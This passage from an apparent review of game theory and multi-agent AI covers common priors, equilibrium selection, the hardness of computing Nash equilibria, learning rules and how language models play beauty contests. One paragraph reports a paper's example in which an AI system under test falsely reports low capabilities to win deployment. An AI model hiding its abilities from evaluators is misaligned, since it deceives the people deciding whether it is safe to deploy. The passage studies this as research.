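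Knowledge of conjectures is probably the hardest condition to meet, because an agent would have to know the exact probabilities that the other agent assigns to its actions. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer could have such knowledge, since the buyer may know that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain and what those statistics are. Two trading agents that rely on the same published data about agents of their type might be in a similar position, but unfamiliar agents meeting for the first time would not.

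Aumann defended the common prior by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Two copies of a model with the same input nearly fit this description. Agents from different developers have learned from different data, which might count as a difference in information. But they also differ in design and training method, which can affect an agent's estimates without giving it information.

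Without a common prior, an equilibrium forecast can fail even in a two-player zero-sum game. Aumann gives an example with these payoffs to player 1, which are also player 2's losses:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: middle | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Player 1: middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Player 1: bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The only equilibrium is top and left. Suppose player 2 is choosing between middle and right, and player 1 thinks it can guess which one two times out of three. By choosing middle or bottom to match, player 1 expects 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3, more than the 2 it would get from top. Player 2 thinks it can avoid player 1's guess two times out of three, so it also expects 3, more than the 2 it would get from left. Both players are rational given their beliefs, and this can be common knowledge. They cannot both earn 3 on average in a zero-sum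 game, but only a common prior would rule out such a pair of beliefs. Player 1 can still guarantee itself at least 1 by playing top, whatever either player believes.

### Choosing among several equilibria

Players who all expect an equilibrium may still expect different ones. A shared custom sometimes makes one equilibrium stand out. Bernheim cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two New Yorkers would go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists would go to the Empire State Building. But a New Yorker meeting a tourist has no obvious choice if each knows the other's habit. AI agents from two developers may face the same difficulty when they meet, even if each has a reliable convention for dealing with agents from its own developer.

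John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of equilibrium selection uses two criteria. One is payoff dominance, which holds when one equilibrium gives every player more than another. In the stag hunt, each hunter gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both hunt hare, so the stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant.

Risk dominance accounts for what players lose if they are wrong about each other. In a game with two players and two actions, it compares what each player loses by leaving each equilibrium while the other stays. A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium loses 1, while one who leaves the hare equilibrium loses 7. Multiplying the two hunters' losses gives 1 for stag and 49 for hare, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is also the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action.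 With those odds, hunting stag earns 4.5 on average and hunting hare earns 7.5. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the hunter is at least seven-eighths sure that the partner will hunt it too.

The two criteria give opposite forecasts here, and rational players need not use either. Bernheim argued that any rule for selecting one equilibrium is a hypothesis about psychology, and that it helps predict behaviour only if the players already find the same equilibrium salient.

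The players might instead agree on an equilibrium beforehand. Bernheim expected such agreements to hold in most cases, because everyone would then anticipate the equilibrium. Aumann challenged this in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), using the stag hunt. A hunter who hunts hare gets 8 if the partner hunts stag and 7 if the partner hunts hare. A hunter who hunts stag gets 9 if the partner does too and 0 otherwise. Each hunter does better when the partner hunts stag, so each would promise to hunt stag whatever they intend to do. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag therefore "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, 2000). A hunter who was less than seven-eighths sure that the partner would hunt stag, and so preferred to hunt hare, has no reason to be surer after the agreement. A message is more credible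 in the leadership vote, where an agent that has decided how to vote wants the other to know it.

Charness reports that this argument persuaded Harsanyi, who in 1995 dropped payoff dominance and kept only risk dominance. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin found the argument strong but suspected that talking would still help. A hunter who expects the partner to believe the promise gets 9 by keeping it and only 8 by breaking it. Farrell thought Aumann's argument was compelling if players choose their action before their message, but much less clear if they choose the message first.

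Charness tested these views on students in Barcelona, who played in pairs and changed partners between rounds. With the payoffs above multiplied by ten, both players chose stag 17 per cent of the time without messages and 86 per cent of the time when one player could first send a written message saying what they intended to do. Senders who promised stag kept their word 89 per cent of the time, just above the seven-eighths at which stag becomes the better choice for their partner. In a prisoner's dilemma, only 12 per cent of those who promised to cooperate did so, which suggests that the stag senders did not simply feel bound by their promises. When senders had to choose their action before writing the message, the results were closer to those without messages, as one would expect from Farrell's distinction.

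Messages worked less well in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark and colleagues, 1997), where both players sent them. A player again had to be seven-eighths sure that the other would choose stag for stag to be the better choice. Charness reports that players announced stag 81 per cent of the time and chose it 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without messages. When both had announced stag, they chose it only half the time. The announcements carried some information, but half is well below seven-eighths, so hare still gave the higher expected payoff.

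### Whether game theory should constrain beliefs

If rationality leaves so many beliefs open, a player could estimate what the others will do instead of looking for equilibria. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) held that a player should maximise its expected payoff under its own probabilities for the others' moves. The philosopher Isaac Levi sets out their reasoning in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*. In their view, no standard of rationality determines what those probabilities should be. Whether the other players are rational, whether they think this player is, and what they want are all empirical questions. A player should use all the evidence about how the others behave, and a game between such players need not end in an equilibrium.

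Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that this approach discards important information: that the players are rational and expect each other to be. In his view, game theory describes what rational play requires under that expectation. He added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they doubt each other's full rationality.

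Aumann agreed with part of this reply. He objected that Kadane and Larkey had ignored a rational player's need to consider how the others reason about it. A player that knows its opponent is rational should assign zero probability to the opponent choosing a dominated action, whatever else it believes. But this may settle little, since mutual rationality rules out nothing in the leadership vote. Aumann obtained a stronger result by adding a common prior, known as the Harsanyi doctrine. If the players' rationality is also common knowledge, the probabilities of their actions form a correlated equilibrium. This concept is broader than Nash equilibrium because it allows players' actions to depend on related signals. So even with the common prior, Harsanyi's information does not generally lead to Nash equilibrium.

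The dispute also depends on whether the evidence shows that the players are rational. If it does, Harsanyi's constraint follows from Kadane and Larkey's own advice to use all the evidence. But when an agent faces a program of unknown quality, the constraint assumes that the program is rational before the agent knows whether it is.

### Agents that disagree about the game

All these arguments assume the players know which game they are in. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. A MAID, or multi-agent influence diagram, is a graph of what each agent can observe, decide and gain. In the paper's extension, each agent has beliefs about which graph is correct and about what the other agents believe, and these beliefs need not come from a common prior.

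The main example is a person testing an AI system whose capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system reports its level, and the person decides whether to deploy it. The person can see the true level and is actually testing honesty. The system's payoff is 1 if the person deploys it and −1 if not. The person's payoff is 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. In one equilibrium of this game, the system always tells the truth and the person deploys it if it does.

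The system, however, wrongly believes that the person cannot see its capability level and is testing for dangerous capabilities, with a payoff to the person of 1 for deploying a weak system and −5 for deploying a strong one. This imagined game has an equilibrium in which the system always reports low capabilities and the person deploys it whenever it does. The person would deploy it because the average payoff would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. So if the system's capabilities are high, it reports that they are low. The person sees that the report is false and does not deploy the system. Their strategies are not an equilibrium of either the real game or the imagined one.

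Foxabbott and colleagues prove that games of this kind still have Nash equilibria under suitable conditions. However, they consider these equilibria unrealistic when agents' beliefs conflict, because the equilibria are inconsistent with common knowledge of rationality. They propose limiting the chain of beliefs to a finite depth and working upwards from the deepest level, giving each agent a best response to what it believes the others will do. To use this method, an observer must know what each agent believes about the game and about the others' beliefs. In the example, the person knows this and can correctly predict that a highly capable system will hide its abilities.

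## Whether agents can compute or learn their way to an equilibrium

Agents that know too little about each other to expect an equilibrium might still reach one. Each could calculate it from the payoffs, or they could adjust to each other over many rounds until none has a reason to change. If either process worked reliably, forecasting an equilibrium would not require the demanding conditions that Aumann and Brandenburger set out.

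### How hard an equilibrium is to find

Nash's proof shows that an equilibrium exists but does not give a practical way to find it. In two-player zero-sum games, linear programming finds one in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for general-sum games, and there is good evidence that none exists.

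The evidence concerns a class of problems known as PPAD, short for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs". *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) explains that these problems always have a solution, because of a parity or fixed-point argument, but have no known efficient algorithm. The standard example is End of the Line, which involves a huge number of points joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow into it and one out of it, so the arrows form separate paths and loops. Given the start of one path, the task is to find any other point where a path starts or ends. Such a point must exist, because the number of points is finite, so the given path has to stop somewhere. But if the points have binary labels n digits long, there can be 2ⁿ of them, and a solver can only look up the neighbours of one point at a time. Following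 the path to its end may therefore take close to 2ⁿ steps.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009) that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Chen and Deng showed that this is true even with two players. Both results also hold for approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating, as long as ε shrinks as the game grows.

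Tolerating a larger error makes the problem easier, but only up to a point. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best polynomial-time methods guarantee an error of about 0.31 with two players and 0.5 with three, when payoffs run from 0 to 1. As players are added, the guaranteed error rises towards 1, which any choice of strategies achieves. To reach a smaller error ε in a two-player game with N actions each, a classic method takes roughly N to the power (log N)/ε² steps. With 1,000 actions and an error of 0.1, the exponent is about 690, ignoring constant factors. Golowich (2026) used GPT-5.6 to show, in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, that no method can do much better in the worst case if two conjectures about PPAD are true.

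In 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of one of these conjectures. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, lists the proof as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". The conjecture, as explained in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), is that certain PPAD problems stay hard even if a solver may violate a small, fixed fraction of the constraints. The other conjecture, PPAD-ETH, is that End of the Line takes close to exponential time. Preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude report refutations of a related, better-known conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis for logic problems. Deng and colleagues point out that these results do not directly contradict PPAD-ETH, which allows for speedups of the size reported.

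Assuming PPAD-ETH, Deng and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve any fixed error below 1 for every number of players, even if a fixed fraction of the players may be far from a best response. Cryptography provides separate evidence. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites a 2022 paper by Bitansky and colleagues that derives the hardness of PPAD from two assumptions that cryptographers use. On balance, the results announced in 2026 strengthen the case that equilibria are hard to find.

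These hardness results concern the worst case. Small games are easy to solve, and so are many large ones with a helpful structure. But the results also limit what agents can learn. If some simple learning rule quickly led agents to an equilibrium in every game, a programmer could find equilibria by simulating those agents, which would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. Unless such an algorithm exists, any simple learning rule must be slow to reach equilibrium in some games or fail to reach it.

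### Fictitious play

The best-known learning rule is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player counts how often the other has used each action, treats these frequencies as the other's mixed strategy, and plays a best response to it. Shoham and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who has played rock, scissors, paper, rock and paper. The player then estimates the opponent's strategy as 40 per cent rock, 40 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors. Against this mixture, paper earns 0.2 on average, scissors 0 and rock −0.2, so the player chooses paper.

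The frequencies of play approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, in nearly all games with two players and two actions each, and in games where repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leaves a single outcome. But the frequencies can converge while the players do badly. Suppose two identical agents use fictitious play in the congestion game, with the same initial beliefs. Each takes the fast line whenever the other has used it less than 4/5 of the time. Because their histories are the same, they always choose the same line. In the long run, each uses the fast line 4/5 of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, but earns an average of only 4/5 × 3 + 1/5 × 2 = 2.8, when it could have guaranteed itself an average of 3.6.

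In other games, even the frequencies never settle. Lloyd Shapley gave an example in 1964 that is equivalent to this one:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1: C | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 wants to choose the same letter as player 2, while player 2 wants to choose the letter after player 1's, with A following C. In the only equilibrium, both players choose A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, and each player's expected payoff is 1/3.

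Suppose player 1 starts with A and player 2 with B, and each switches only when another action looks strictly better. Player 1 switches to B to match. Once player 1 has played B more often than A, player 2 switches to C, and player 1 later follows. Play goes from AB to BB, BC, CC, CA, AA and back to AB. It stays at these seven pairs for 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19 and 29 rounds, respectively. The stays get longer because new observations have to outweigh a longer history, so the action frequencies keep oscillating.

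The players' combined payoff is higher in the cycle than in equilibrium. Each pair of actions in the cycle gives 1 to one player and 0 to the other, for a total of 1 per round, compared with 2/3 in equilibrium.

### Learning about whole strategies

Fudenberg and Levine, in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning* (2007), note that fictitious play can be rational for a player who is convinced that the opponent's actions come from a fixed but unknown distribution. That conviction is wrong if the opponent is learning too. Kalai and Lehrer, in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), consider players who have beliefs about the opponent's strategy for the whole repeated game, which may itself be a way of learning. Each player starts with prior probabilities for these strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to its current beliefs.

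Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players learn to predict each other and that their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem requires each player's prior to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it must not give zero probability to anything that can actually happen in play.

A prior that looks reasonable can fail this condition. In an example from Shoham and colleagues, a rock-paper-scissors player thinks the opponent is equally likely to randomise equally in every round or to play rock at least twice before randomising. If the opponent instead plays paper every time, the player becomes certain after the first round that the opponent is randomising. The player never learns the real strategy, because its prior gives an endless run of paper zero probability, and it keeps thinking that all three of its own actions are equally good.

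Even when the theorem applies, it may not give much of a forecast, because a repeated game usually has many equilibria. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for instance, both permanent defection and lasting cooperation can be equilibria if the players care enough about the future. Shoham and colleagues also point out that the players' beliefs become correct only about what they can observe, so they may stay wrong about how the opponent would have reacted to actions they never tried.

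John Nachbar objected in 1997 that learning and optimising can conflict. As Kang (2026) summarises the problem in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, players often cannot keep a grain of truth while also playing a best response after every possible history. As a rough example, suppose two players in a guessing game each have the same list of strategies that the other might use. A player that can detect and exploit every strategy on the list may need a more complicated strategy than any of them. The other player's list then leaves out the strategy this player actually uses, so it lacks a grain of truth.

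Thomas Norman offered a partial solution in 2022. Players need to predict and respond well only along the course play actually takes, which is possible except in a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors.

### Games that defeat whole classes of learning rules

Foster and Young proved a stronger result in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). In some games, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. In these games, one player wants to match the other's action and the other wants to mismatch, and the payoffs are changed by small random amounts. Each player knows its own payoffs but not the other's. A rational player picks one action for certain unless its actions look exactly equally good. But if the opponent could predict that choice, the opponent would pick the action that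 defeats it, and the choice would no longer be rational.

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), dropped the assumption of perfect rationality. They call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. Agents from different developers would normally have to use such rules. They proved that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. One difficulty is that in a mixed equilibrium, as in the congestion game, each agent's probability depends on the other's payoffs, which an uncoupled rule does not use.

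Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that uncoupled players can get around this theorem and find an equilibrium if they experiment at random and remember some past rounds, although the search can take very long in large games. Players who minimise regret instead approach a correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium.

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues allowed the learning rule to depend on everyone's payoffs. They proved that in some games, any learning process of the kind they study has starting points from which play does not end at a Nash equilibrium. They concluded that Nash equilibria are "fundamentally incomplete as predictors of long term behavior".

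That proof relies on a degenerate game, one with a special coincidence among its payoffs. According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), non-degenerate games do have processes that always reach an equilibrium. However, the paper conjectures that if every game had such a process with steps that are easy to compute, all PPAD problems would have fast algorithms. Milionis and colleagues also show, without relying on a coincidence, that a positive share of all games have no process that converges, in a suitable technical sense, to approximate equilibria. Their numerical results support this for errors of up to 0.09.

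Piliouras (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, found a similar obstacle in games where players adjust continuous quantities and seek only a local equilibrium, where no player can gain, to a first approximation, by a small adjustment. The learning process has to bring every starting point to the set of equilibria while leaving the equilibria in place. If the equilibria form a loop, this is impossible, just as a drumhead can't be shrunk onto its rim without tearing. Piliouras gives a zero-sum example in which the equilibria are a six-sided loop and a separate point. No continuous, deterministic process that leaves these equilibria in place can make the whole set a stable destination from every start. Similar obstacles affect approximate equilibria in nearby games. Fictitious play still converges in ordinary two-player zero-sum games. The example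 differs from those games because its payoffs are not concave, so a player who can't gain by a small change may still gain by a large one.

### Language-model agents that sample from their beliefs

Kang responds to this pessimism with a convergence theorem for language-model agents. Unlike Kalai and Lehrer's players, these agents do not play an exact best response to their beliefs, because their choices are partly random. In Kang's model, which he calls posterior-sampling best response (PS-BR), an agent randomly picks one possible opponent strategy according to its current beliefs and plays a best response to it.

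When payoffs are between 0 and 1, an agent that acts on one strategy sampled from its beliefs, instead of on its full beliefs, has an expected loss of at most the probability that two independent samples would differ. If the agent gives one strategy probability 0.9 and another 0.1, its expected loss is at most 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. This loss approaches zero as the agent becomes more certain. Kang proves that, with probability 1, play eventually gets close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game and stays close.

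The theorem has several conditions. Each agent considers a finite set of opponent strategies, which must include the opponent's actual strategy. The evidence must eventually single out that strategy, or others that call for the same response. Agents must also carry out the plans they select. Finally, Kang excludes Norman's problem class. In these games, any player who committed to a single action and let the others respond would get less than the lowest payoff the others could otherwise force on it. This rules out Shapley's game and rock-paper-scissors, where a player committed to rock would always face paper.

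The menu condition is hard to meet when both agents learn. Kang points out that a learning agent still has a fixed strategy in the relevant sense, because its prior and its rules for updating beliefs and choosing actions determine how it responds to any history. The other agent's menu must therefore include this entire learning procedure. Developers who don't know how other agents work would have trouble writing such a menu.

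Kang tested Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, with three decision rules. Under the base rule, the model chose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. Under social chain of thought (SCoT), it predicted the opponent's next action and then responded to that prediction. Under PS-BR, it picked a label for the opponent's strategy from a menu, and a program then simulated candidate replies and chose the best one.

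The five games included a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes. In "Promo", two sellers choose between regular prices, promotions and a price war. In "Samaritan", a helper decides whether to help someone who may work or shirk, and in "Lemons", a seller chooses a product's quality while a buyer decides whether to buy. Two copies of the model with the same decision rule played each other for at least 200 rounds, after which the game continued with probability 0.75 each round. Kang ran each combination 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

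In the first test, Kang counted any round in which the two actions matched either a single-round equilibrium or a specified cooperative path. In the second, Kang counted only rounds that matched the cooperative path, and used the prompt to describe the cooperative strategies and tell each agent to expect strongly that the other might follow them. Kang also repeated both tests without telling the agents the payoffs, which they had to learn from noisy private rewards. The results below are percentages, in the order base, SCoT and PS-BR.

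| Game | Any equilibrium, payoffs known | Cooperative path, payoffs known | Any equilibrium, payoffs unknown | Cooperative path, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 99.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 15 / 72.7 |
| Promo | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 70.9 / 100 | 0 / 3.6 / 75.9 |
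| Samaritan | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 99.5 | 69.1 / 60 / 90.5 | 5 / 4.5 / 79.1 |
| Lemons | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 94.5 / 100 / 100 | 10 / 5 / 75 |

The first score is lenient. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual defection and mutual cooperation pass, and in the coordination game, two players choosing at random would pass half the time. The second score is much stricter, and only PS-BR did well on it. This fits Kang's theory, which implies that agents that look only one move ahead can reach a single-round equilibrium but should not be expected to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards.

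However, the prompt gave both agents the same favourable expectation, which strangers would lack, so Kang interprets the second test as showing that agents can carry out a cooperative plan once they have suitable beliefs. The program that simulated the replies also did much of the planning, so the success cannot be credited to the model alone. Kang's question is about independently developed agents, but every match was self-play, so the experiment does not show how a PS-BR agent would do against a different model, or even against the same model using SCoT.

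### Whether convergence is the right test

The players in Shapley's game never reach equilibrium, and together they earn more than they would there. In the congestion game, the frequencies of play converge, but both players earn less than they could have guaranteed themselves. Shoham and colleagues asked whether it should worry anyone when learning does not converge to equilibrium, and why researchers focus more on the play that agents converge to than on their payoffs. They answered that it depends on the purpose of the research, and they distinguished five purposes.

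Some researchers use learning rules to compute equilibria, as Brown intended with fictitious play, so those rules must converge. Others want to describe how people, animals or organisations learn, so their models have to fit observed behaviour. A third group, whose agenda Shoham and colleagues call normative, asks which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other. One such question is whether a player who uses fictitious play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma would gain by switching to another rule if its opponent uses Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

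The last two agendas are about how agents should learn. In the first, one designer controls a whole team with a common goal and judges a learning method by how well the team performs and how much computation and communication it needs. Equilibrium rarely matters here, because the agents are not free to deviate. In the second, a designer controls a single agent among others with their own interests and wants it to earn a high payoff against the opponents it is likely to meet. This is the problem Tennenholtz posed. Shoham and colleagues write that here "Convergence to an equilibrium is not a goal in and of itself."

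Fudenberg and Levine replied that economists mainly aim to describe and predict play, including when it will resemble an equilibrium and what will happen if it doesn't. They saw little use in the normative agenda, because it assumes that the learning rules start in equilibrium with each other, when the question is why play should reach equilibrium at all. They agreed that convergence should not be the main reason to study a learning rule. A rule should first plausibly approximate how players behave in some case of interest.

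They also objected to using the rock-paper-scissors tournament as evidence against equilibrium, because the winner of a tournament need not have played an equilibrium strategy, even if the entrants as a whole were close to equilibrium. They thought the right test was whether some strategy would do better on average against the whole field. They added that learning depends on who meets whom. Two players who meet every round may try to influence each other, but a player in a large, anonymous population has little reason to, so simple rules that account only for the current round can be nearly optimal.

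Peter Stone thought that even the five agendas relied too heavily on game theory. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, gives the example of simulated robot soccer, in which each player has ten teammates and eleven opponents and makes ten decisions a second with incomplete information. This is technically a game, but Stone saw little hope of finding any equilibrium with the methods of the time, and little benefit in writing it down as a game. The practical problem was to decide which parts of the task the agents should learn. Stone's own agents learned how and where to pass against particular opponents without explicitly modeling what those opponents were likely to do.

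## How language-model agents play compared with equilibrium predictions

Researchers have tested language models in the standard games of experimental economics because theorems about learning cannot show how particular agents will behave. The same kind of model may play close to equilibrium in one game and far from it in another, and a small change in the prompt can greatly change how it plays.

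### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The name goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers find prettiest. Two-thirds of the average can never exceed 67, so a guess above 67 makes no sense. If nobody guesses above 67, a guess above 44 makes no sense either, and so on. The process ends at 0, and everyone choosing 0 is the only equilibrium. (If the players must choose whole numbers, everyone choosing 1 is a second one.)

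People do not play this way at first. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) recounts Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, in which students' first guesses averaged 36.7 and nobody chose 0. Against 17 such students, a guess of about 24 would have hit the target, while the equilibrium guess of 0 would have missed it by 23. When Nagel repeated the game and announced the results after each round, the guesses fell towards 0. Equilibrium therefore predicted the guesses of experienced players better than those of beginners, which fits Maskin's defence of it.

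### Level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal response

Economists have proposed several other ways to predict first guesses. One of them, level-k reasoning, sorts players by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player does not think strategically and might pick any number, for an average of 50. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player best-responds to level-1 players and guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. An average of 36.7 suggests that most people take one or two steps, and some take none.

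These predictions depend on what level-0 players do. If they all picked 100, level-1 players would guess 67 and level-2 players 44. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) repeats an experiment that measured this instead of assuming it. Each participant wrote a suggested guess and a message to a teammate before seeing the teammate's suggestion, so the messages showed how each person reasoned alone. In the original experiment, about a fifth of the participants were classed as non-strategic. More than a decade later, new participants held much the same beliefs about level-0 players, although their own guesses were lower.

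A level-2 player in this theory wrongly believes that everyone else is at level 1. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, players expect a mixture of all lower levels. *The Architecture of Illusion* (2026) considers a population in which every player who has reached one level has the same chance of going on to the next. If that chance is one half, there are twice as many level-0 as level-1 players. A level-2 player who knows this expects an average of 44.4 and guesses 29.6, instead of the 22 they would guess if they believed everyone else was at level 1.

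Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, modifies Nash equilibrium to allow for mistakes. Players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and they correctly anticipate each other's mistakes. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λu), where u is its expected payoff and λ measures how precisely players respond to payoffs. At λ = 0 they choose all actions with equal probability, and as λ grows their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

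In the stag hunt, suppose each hunter hunts stag with probability p. Stag then earns 9p and hare earns 7 + p, so quantal response equilibrium requires p = 1/(1 + exp(λ(7 − 8p))). At λ = 0.5, the only solution is about p = 0.03. Nash equilibrium allows both hunters to choose stag or both to choose hare, but quantal response equilibrium at this precision predicts hare almost every time.

Each of these theories has parameters that the analyst must estimate, such as the share of players at each level or the value of λ, whereas Nash equilibrium needs only the payoffs. The extra parameters can help these theories fit data better, but estimating them requires records of similar players in similar games, which may not exist for a new AI system.

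### What language models guess

Alekseenko and colleagues ran 16 versions of the contest on five models from 2024 and 2025, collecting 50 separate answers from each model in each version. In the prompt, they explained the rules, described the opponents, and told the model it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. They also asked for a number and the reasoning behind it. The table gives the average guesses when the opponents were 17 students, along with the guess that would have hit the target against students who guessed as Nagel's did.

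| | Target: two-thirds of the average | Target: half of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Students in 1995 | 36.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 9.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Guess that hits the target | 24.0 | 13.1 |

All five models guessed lower than people, which Alekseenko and colleagues describe as more sophisticated play, but a lower guess is not always closer to the target. In the first game, Llama 4 Maverick came closest to equilibrium and would have been furthest from the target, while GPT-4o mini, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, would have been closest. In the second game, Claude Sonnet 4 would have been closest. The prompt makes these results harder to interpret because it did not mention a prize, and a model told that it has a student's abilities may be imitating a student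 rather than trying to beat one.

All five models adjusted to their opponents, guessing lower against the audience of a game theory conference than against first-year economics students. Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 20.6 against the students and 15.3 against the conference audience. The adjustment was sensible, because people at such a conference had averaged 19.0, compared with 29.3 for the students.

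The two-player game is the only version in which the equilibrium strategy, guessing 0, is safe. The target is two-thirds of the midpoint between the two guesses, so the lower guess always wins and 0 can never lose. This makes 0 weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than any other guess, whatever the opponent does, and is sometimes better. Yet the models' average guesses ranged from 0.9 to 26.0 and still depended on the opponent. Alekseenko and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the models' explanations, and it found none that identified 0 as a dominant strategy. People often miss this too. In the original experiment, only 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of a professional audience chose 0.

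The models' guesses also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers rephrased the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess in the standard game with students rose from 22.2 to 33.5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 14.9 to 7.5. When they disguised the game as a television show in which contestants put stones in a pot, Llama 4 Maverick answered 0 every time in 10 of the 16 versions. The order of the models stayed broadly the same, but predicting any one model's guess would have required knowing the exact prompt.

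Larger models tended to guess lower. In the standard game, Llama models with 1 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters averaged 53.0, 34.1 and 17.7. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Guesses mostly fell with size up to 14 billion, but the largest model answered about 44.4 at every temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. This guess alone is not enough to determine the model's level, which depends on the number it started from. If it started from 50, the guess falls between levels 0 and 1. If it started from 100, the guess is at level 2, because multiplying 100 by two-thirds twice gives 44.4.

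A guess near equilibrium may be weak evidence that a model reasons deeply. One of Teo's smaller models, with 3 billion parameters stored at 8-bit precision, guessed 44.5 on average. When Teo compressed the same model to 4 bits, its average guess dropped to 0.9, close to the equilibrium. Teo treats this as an artefact of the compression, since rounding a model's parameters is unlikely to make it reason more deeply.

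People's guesses are spread over several levels, but each of Teo's models concentrated on one or two numbers. Raising the temperature only widened the spread around those numbers. A forecaster who doesn't know which models are taking part therefore can't make up for it by adding random error to one model's answers.

In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the beauty contest against records of people's guesses. They scored each model by the share of sessions it would have won, which is a better measure of good play than closeness to 0. Across the benchmark's other tasks, general-purpose models underestimated how much people differ but were relatively good at predicting their average response, which is most of what a player needs to know in a large beauty contest.

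In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, agents reasoned at levels between 0 and 1, below the usual human results, although some other studies find that models think further ahead than people. The agents' guesses moved towards equilibrium when the game was repeated, and moved faster in groups that mixed different types of agent.

### People who expect models to play the equilibrium

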